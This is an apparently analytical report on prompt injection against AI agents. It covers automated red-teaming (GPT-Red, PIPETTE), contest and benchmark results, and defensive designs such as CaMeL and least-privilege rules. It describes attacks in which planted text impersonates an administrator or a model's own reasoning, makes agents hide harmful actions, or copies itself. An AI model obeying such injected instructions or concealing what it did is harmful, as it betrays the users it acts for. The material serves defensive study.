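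In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single trick worked on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks written for one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

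An early version of GPT-Red found an attack in which planted text imitates the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached. Ye and colleagues independently found the same attack, which fits their diagnosis. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

### GPT-Red and human red-teamers

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition in late 2025, which OpenAI rebuilt internally with GPT-5.1 as the target. They differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

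Some of this lead comes from practice on the target rather than from skill. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the defender first, and GPT-Red, which could also query the defender, did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The comparison couldn't measure that ability because the organisers had already chosen the scenarios and goals.

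OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, but incomplete information about the real agent's model and software. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and testing of new safeguards was under way in July.

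The vending machine is one informal case, but it suggests that a good imitation of a system is enough to prepare an attack on the real one. Outsiders can build imitations too, so OpenAI's private records may give it less of a lead than it hopes.

### What changed in later models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the new model in several ways. The tests differ greatly in how much they resemble the training:

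| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted | How new they were to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% | From the attacker used in training |
| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | 100% | Written earlier, for older models |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | over 96% | Familiar attacker, unfamiliar scenarios |
| Attacks, datasets and a type of task held back from training | just over 50% to 89% | Deliberately unfamiliar |

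The first row is weak evidence because GPT-5.6 had learned from this attacker. The second is a static test. The third is partly adaptive, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6. A harder test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6.

The last row shows best whether the lessons carry over to new attacks. For part of this test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training. Resistance still rose on every set, though on the hardest one nearly half the attacks got through. (Errors in the automatic grading account for some of the failures.)

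GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Wallace and colleagues got better evidence of cause from a smaller experiment, in which they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could refine its attacks by querying the defender, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

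OpenAI says that the training left the model's ordinary abilities unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Automated attackers were known to repeat themselves, as OpenAI said when it published *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The paper proposed ways to make attacks more varied while keeping them effective. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported how this repetition might affect a model trained on such attacks.

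The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated agent tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. One attack was static, and the other two could revise an injection about 250 times. They repeated the experiment with a second small model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, which teaches the model to copy what it did before the injection was planted.

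The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
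| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four settings, the model trained on the larger PISmith collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the security site Help Net Security, led with this result and noted that the test was small and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The pattern depends heavily on the first row, since the other differences are only one or two tasks. In that row, the PISmith-trained model also completed more ordinary tasks than the other (61% against 55%), so it may have been hijacked more often partly because it carried out more of whatever instructions it read.

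The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on more attacks makes a model easier to hijack than leaving it untrained. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best results in every row, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself.

He and colleagues think the problem was lack of variety. Suppose an attack program often succeeds by pretending the user's task is already finished. It earns the same reward for reusing that trick on the next task as for finding a new one, so training gives it little incentive to look further. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that their program satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

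To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies and had another model grade how fully that set explained attacks from elsewhere, then converted the grades to a score from 0 to 1. If a program kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.6.

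PIPETTE does better because it pays the attack program a bonus for novelty:

bonus = *S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the grade for how fully known strategies explain the attack. A reworded old attack earns almost no bonus because its *E* is close to 1, and a failed attack earns none, however original it is. The program regularly adds new strategies to the stock of known ones, so it can't keep earning the bonus by repeating a single discovery.

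This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the three collections differ in size and in how the programs gathered them. He and colleagues don't claim that repetition was the only cause.

The experiment also shows that crude training can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40% of them before any adversarial training and only 15% after learning to copy from RL-Hammer's collection. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this drop partly by comparing how likely each word of the agent's output would be if someone had told it to ignore the injection or to obey it. The agent learns which words contributed to the failure, instead of learning only that the whole attempt failed. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

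The researchers tested three models against an attacker that could revise its injections, and it hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of them. But the attacker was a small model, and Kurakin and colleagues have shown how much stronger a defence can look when it is tested against a weak attacker.

### Attacks from outside

An automated attacker pursues only the goals its developer gives it, and searches only in the places its developer specifies. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that injections could copy themselves from one message or file to the next, like a computer worm. The company found them by giving a GPT-Red-style attacker the additional goal of making the model repeat the injected text where others would read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). Self-copying is now one of the attacker's goals in training future models. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools,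 according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

Outsiders can supply ideas that a developer lacks. OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its models before release since 2022. A bug bounty invites anyone to look for flaws and offers to pay those who report one privately. Bounties work well for conventional software, where engineers can usually trace a report to a particular piece of code and fix it, and can easily recognise a second report of the same flaw. With prompt injection, a company has to decide whether a reworded attack counts as a new discovery. If it pays for every wording that works, it rewards the same repetition that He and colleagues found in attack programs. The company is likely to learn more if it pays for new routes to real harm, such as getting private data out of an account, because the attacker then has to get past the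 guardrails and permissions as well as the model.

Public competitions attract many more attempts, but usually on scenarios the organisers chose. Their results also become outdated quickly, because newer models such as GPT-5.6 resist nearly all the winning attacks. These attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

### When training raises an attacker's costs

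If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Cutting *p* from 10% to 0.1% raises that from 10 attempts to 1,000. This is a real obstacle for someone who has to email one particular executive's assistant and will arouse suspicion after a few tries, but it matters less to someone who posts text on a web page that thousands of agents read. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in the company's own tests. If attackers' attempts were like those in the tests, about one in 35 would succeed.

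Two models with the same average resistance to attacks can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. Suppose one model obeys any injection 1% of the time, and another resists 99 kinds of injection completely but always obeys the hundredth. Both resist 99% of attacks in a test that uses every kind equally. An attacker needs about 100 tries for each success against the first model. Against the second, an attacker who has found the hundredth kind succeeds every time and can tell others how. Training on thousands of versions of a few attacks is likely to produce something like the second model.

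To learn which kind of model it has, a developer can train a new attacker against the finished model and count how many queries each success takes. But the result holds only for the moves the attacker is allowed to make. GPT-Red's rules define those moves, just as Δ defines the allowed changes in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a few files, so its results provide little evidence about an attacker who can plant several texts that support one another. Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and plan to extend its training in those areas.

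### Why OpenAI expects no complete solution

In describing the Atlas update, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or passwords. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, covered the statement under the headline *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, and noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had given a similar warning the same month.

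OpenAI gives several reasons why prompt injection is hard to defend against. An agent may encounter hostile text in any email, shared document, calendar invitation or web page, so nobody can list all the places to defend. Attackers will keep adapting. The nature of prompt injection also makes it hard to offer a firm guarantee like the one parameterised queries give against SQL injection. Adversarial training makes an agent less likely to produce a harmful continuation, but the agent can still produce one.

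OpenAI has some interest in lowering expectations for its Atlas browser, since customers may forgive a failure they were told to expect. It has a larger interest in customers trusting the browser with their email, which makes the admission more credible. Better results haven't changed its position, as Wallace and colleagues still described robustness as far from solved in July 2026. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks on Atlas harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of any site a task doesn't require, so that a successful attack can reach fewer of their accounts.

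## How hard current systems are to attack

Developers who aim to make attacks harder can judge their progress partly by counting how many attempts a success takes. The largest public count for AI agents comes from a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised with leading developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in March that 464 people had made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with some successes against every model.

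### The Gray Swan contest

Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email, reviewing code or using a website through screenshots. The contestant could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, like an email or a code comment. An attack succeeded if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action and the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. The agent obeys instructions in a fake marketing email, marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and leaves it out of the summary.

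An attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid it. This requirement makes sense because users tend to read only the final reply, but it lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the action in about half of those, which gives a success rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. It took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but its reply usually did not hide it.

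The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count every trial, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

The rules mostly favoured the attacker. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Contestants could also watch the result and try again. Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off their guardrails, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist. But contestants could plant only one text and had no second turn in which to build on a partial success.

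Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. This is reasonable given the test conditions, but it doesn't account for attackers' skill. The rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An attacker as good as the best contestants would succeed more often than the average.

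Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design, and an Anthropic model came out best. This is less worrying because the website gave the models random aliases, so contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Researchers from OpenAI, Meta and both government institutes also co-wrote the paper.

#### A steady supply of successes

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The success rate didn't fall for long, as it might have if contestants were using up a model's weaknesses, or rise for long, as it might have if they were learning. Dziemian and colleagues say this confirms that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack.

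Contestants may have kept succeeding without finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and someone who changed a few words of a working attack could score again. In the largest group of near-identical attacks, one person used a single template to score 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. He and colleagues found that attack programs repeat themselves in much the same way.

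Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were also confined to 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round), whereas attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

#### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks did succeed less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

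The researchers conclude that robustness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are. This is plausible, but thirteen models are too few to settle it. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation with capability runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a strong link is still possible.

#### Which attacks carry over

Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who beats the strongest model has a good chance against the rest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, so an attacker may learn little about beating the strongest models by practising on a weak one that anyone can download.

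Successful attacks did not always work again on the same model. Gray Swan judged each attack only once per model during the contest, so some successes were partly luck. An attacker whose text fails can send it again and may succeed.

### How much persistence helps

How much extra attempts help an attacker depends on how successes are spread across scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. For rival models, the rate was as high as 92%.

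These rates are much higher than the 0.5% in the contest because Gray Swan had selected attacks that already worked on several models, as Anthropic explains in the system card for Opus 4.5, the test report it published with the model. One version of the benchmark has only indirect injections, and the other adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from, so they may not be comparable with figures for indirect injection alone.

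If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 4.7%, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38% in ten attempts, and

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99% in a hundred.

The real figure for ten attempts is a little lower than this, and the figure for a hundred is much lower. We should expect a shortfall if scenarios differ in difficulty, because attacks succeed early in the easy ones and most later attempts are made on the hard ones.

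The size of the shortfall gives a rough idea of how much they differ. Suppose that in a share *s* of the scenarios each attempt works with probability *q*, and that in the rest no attempt ever works. The success rate is then *s* × *q* for one attempt and

*s* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*]

for *k* attempts. Setting *s* to 63% and *q* to 7.5% gives the right figures for one attempt and for a hundred. It also predicts 34% for ten attempts, very close to the reported 33.6%.

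Three numbers are too few to prove that the scenarios fall into two such groups, but a smoother spread of difficulty fits less well. When a beta distribution, a common way to describe a varying probability, is matched to the first two figures, it predicts about 85% for a hundred attempts. So in more than a third of the scenarios, these attacks seem to have almost never worked.

In this simple model, an attacker who picks a vulnerable scenario needs about 13 attempts on average to succeed. After sixty straight failures, the scenario is almost certainly a resistant one, and a sensible attacker would move on to a different target or kind of attack.

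A scenario may resist every attempt because the model handles that situation well or because the benchmark doesn't contain the right attack. Gray Swan drew its hundred attempts from a fixed collection of existing attacks, and nobody revised them after each failure. An attacker who adapts, as the contestants in Nasr and colleagues' experiment did, could therefore exceed the 63%.

Extra attempts also helped much less than the simple formula predicts when the attacker could adapt. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built (OpenAI's GPT-Red is an in-house equivalent). With reasoning switched on, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded in 10% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 45%.

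### Newer models

Gray Swan has built a new benchmark from later contests. Like the old one, it contains attacks that worked across several models, but it covers only indirect injection. Anthropic used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. By its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt or within 15. A dash means Anthropic's text gives no figure.

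| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, within 15 | September, 1 attempt | September, within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |

The July and September columns aren't comparable because the attacks, the scenarios and some of the filters that Anthropic left on during the test changed between them. Opus 5's September figure is more than double its July one, but that doesn't show that the model became more vulnerable. In each version of the test, the Claude models did best by a wide margin. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the other models in September, and attacks on most of the rest succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time.

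Anthropic published this comparison and so had an interest in the result, but the rules don't seem to have favoured its Claude models. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection, while competitors' models ran in their public versions, with any protections those include. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because contestants tailor their attacks to their target and such models do worse.

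How robust GPT-5.6 Sol sounds depends on whether the figure counts single or repeated attempts. The model resisted 96.9% of single attempts, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded one time in five. If the attempts had been independent, that attacker would have succeeded about 38% of the time, so here too some scenarios were much harder than others. The 97.13% that OpenAI reported for the later GPT-6 Sol also counts single attacks, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests with different attacks, so it can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol in this table. The results that Kurakin and colleagues reported for Gemini 4 Argon don't belong in the same columns either, because they come from adaptive attackers.

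Models also change faster than the published comparisons do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, about ten weeks after the September card.

### One model, five results

The September card includes several other tests of Opus 5, with results ranging from almost complete resistance to almost complete failure. Opus 5 had reasoning switched on for all the results in this table. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's safeguards against injection added. Most of the tests used probes, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. The browser test used "auto mode", which also has a second filter that can block dangerous actions.

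| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Chance or number of scenarios with at least one success | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts | – |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.18% | 1 of 14 within 200 attempts | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, professional red-teamers' attacks | 2.09% | 7 of 110 within 10 attempts | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, older Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 within 200 attempts | 11 of 40 |
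| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts | 40 of 40 |

The last two rows use the same 40 coding scenarios but different attackers. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. As with Gemini 4 Argon, the weaker attacker made the model look safer than it was.

Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Few real attackers will know a victim's task so precisely, though they can practise on similar coding projects. The 90.93% is best read as what can happen when an attacker has prepared thoroughly for a known situation.

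Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

The red-teamers developed their browser attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. None got past auto mode in 1,100 attempts against Opus 5, but the test didn't measure how well auto mode would do against people working specifically to defeat it.

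How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of task, though there is no settled ranking of safe and unsafe uses. VentureBeat highlighted Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8, in which attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 31.5% in the browser, and noted that other developers don't break their results down this way. Both figures are for the model without injection safeguards. Auto mode cut the browser figure to 0.08%, and Anthropic's browser products always have at least the probes switched on. In Gray Swan's contest, agents were hijacked least often in coding (2.51% of attempts) and most often when using tools such as email and shopping services (4.82%).

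#### When a safeguard hands the task to a weaker model

In its September tests, Anthropic found a problem that it would have missed by testing each model alone. Fable 5.1 has a filter for hacking-related requests, meant to stop people from misusing the model's hacking skills. When the filter flags a request, the product sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

The coding attacks often set off this filter, which was meant to prevent a different kind of misuse but made these attacks easier. In the test with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

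Opus 5 probably had the same problem. The older attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 in July, when Anthropic tested the model alone, and in 2.68% in September, when more than half of the model's requests went to Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 never handed over a request in this test, and the attacker's success rate against it with reasoning on stayed at about 0.3%. The stronger attacker, though, also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

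These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter didn't choose requests at random. The attacks that reached Fable 5.1 looked the least like hacking, and they may also have been weaker. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the handover made no noticeable difference. Attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time against the older models and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. A company needs to test the whole arrangement of models and filters, since that is what it deploys.

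### Measuring jailbreaks in hours

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how hard models are to jailbreak by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole range of harmful requests. Such a method is more useful to a criminal than one forbidden answer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

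This is a large improvement, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The institute also found that the strength of safeguards varied widely by topic and by provider. A model that takes hours to break on biology may take much less time on another subject, and a rival company's model may take less time on biology. The experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

The hours an attack takes are easier to relate to a real attacker's effort than a success rate is. Seven hours would put off someone acting on impulse, but a professional could do the work in a single working day. The attacker also has to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then reuse or share it until the developer blocks it. The time needed to find it is therefore a poor guide to the effort each later use takes.

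### Six thousand failed emails

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on the agent software OpenClaw and used Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions included a few lines telling it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Simon Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended the account because it received so many emails.

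Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, found the result surprising and took it as a sign that developers' training against injection is working. The result is also evidence against the idea that anyone can hijack an assistant with a cleverly worded email.

If all the attempts had been equally good and independent, 6,000 failures would make a success rate above about 1 in 2,000 unlikely. But that figure describes only the people who happened to take part. They sent about three emails each, which gave them little chance to learn from failure, while the average contestant in Gray Swan's contest made nearly 600 attempts. The challenge also tested only one assistant, with one set of instructions and one secret to protect.

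Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed. Anthropic's coding tests support this caution, since a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%.

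## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

Developers can also assume that a model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit what the system can do when that happens. David C gives this advice in the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Language models have no boundary between instructions and data, and filters, special training and markers around untrusted text only imitate one. David C therefore recommends using conventional software to restrict the system's actions whatever the model outputs. If the owner can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

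SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites and few owners had protected them. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins. David C thinks a similar wave may follow as companies build language models into most of their software. That wave may be harder to end. Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, removed almost no features from websites, whereas restrictions on an AI agent prevent some of the work people want from it.

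### Fewer permissions

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. David C relays a version for language models from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't search the user's inbox or send mail in the user's name, so an assistant shouldn't be able to do so while reading a stranger's email. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent an email assistant from doing most of its job.

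Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It builds on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
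- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's example is an email bot that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Without A, the bot reads only messages from trusted senders and never receives the spam. Without B, it works in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. For an ordinary inbox, only the last of these leaves much of an assistant. (Even the bot that reads only friends' messages is exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account.)

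In the online discussion *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with A and C isn't safe just because it has no private data, since it could still, for example, fill in web forms with whatever an attacker dictated. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious results of prompt injection, and lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the less serious results that remain.

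### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent can keep more of its abilities if the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs, all based on the principle that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

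- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer-service bot might be able to fetch a link to the last order or point to the password page, and nothing else.
- **Plan then execute.** The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call, but it can change the wording of an email that the plan already includes.
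- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model handles each document and returns something tightly restricted, such as yes or no. If the job is to find invoices, a hostile file can get itself counted as one but can't affect the other files.
- **Dual model.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the results by name, without reading them.
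- **Code then execute.** The planning model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's own words once it has turned them into, say, a database query. A customer who tries to talk a chatbot into a discount then can't influence how it words the final quote.

Willison proposed the dual-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out a gap in it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs exactly as written and sends the attacker the document.

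### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap by tracking where every piece of data came from. It is a code-then-execute design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder and says that Bob's address is in the latest email:

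1. The planning model receives the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address too, because it came from the email.
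4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

An attacker who controls the email can still change the address in step 3, but the changed address carries a tag that stops it from passing unnoticed in step 4.

Tags can also record who may read something. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rule. If an agent computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

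readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and the agent may send *z* to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*z*). If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Cara. Trust works similarly, so anything that an agent computes partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses what the tags add. A fooled quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply, which the fixed plan would then send, but the tags let the interpreter block it. The tags have to cover the program's choices as well as its data, because if the program acts differently depending on whether the notes say yes or no, anyone who can observe its action learns the answer.

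Somebody also has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL blocks almost all attacks on AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks that Nasr and colleagues used. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the full benchmark. But the agent using CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own design. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their own set-up, which may account for some of the failures.

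Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much the policies hinder the system separately from how much the fixed plan does. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks on and off. The attack figures in the table cover only the runs that finished.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
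| GPT-5.2, no policy checks | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policy checks | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of extra attacks, but they are more useful than these results on the AgentDojo benchmark suggest. In 97 of the benchmark's 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so the fixed plan normally stops it without the checks. AgentDojo's attacks are also static, whereas a serious attacker targeting CaMeL would try to corrupt the data, which the checks protect.

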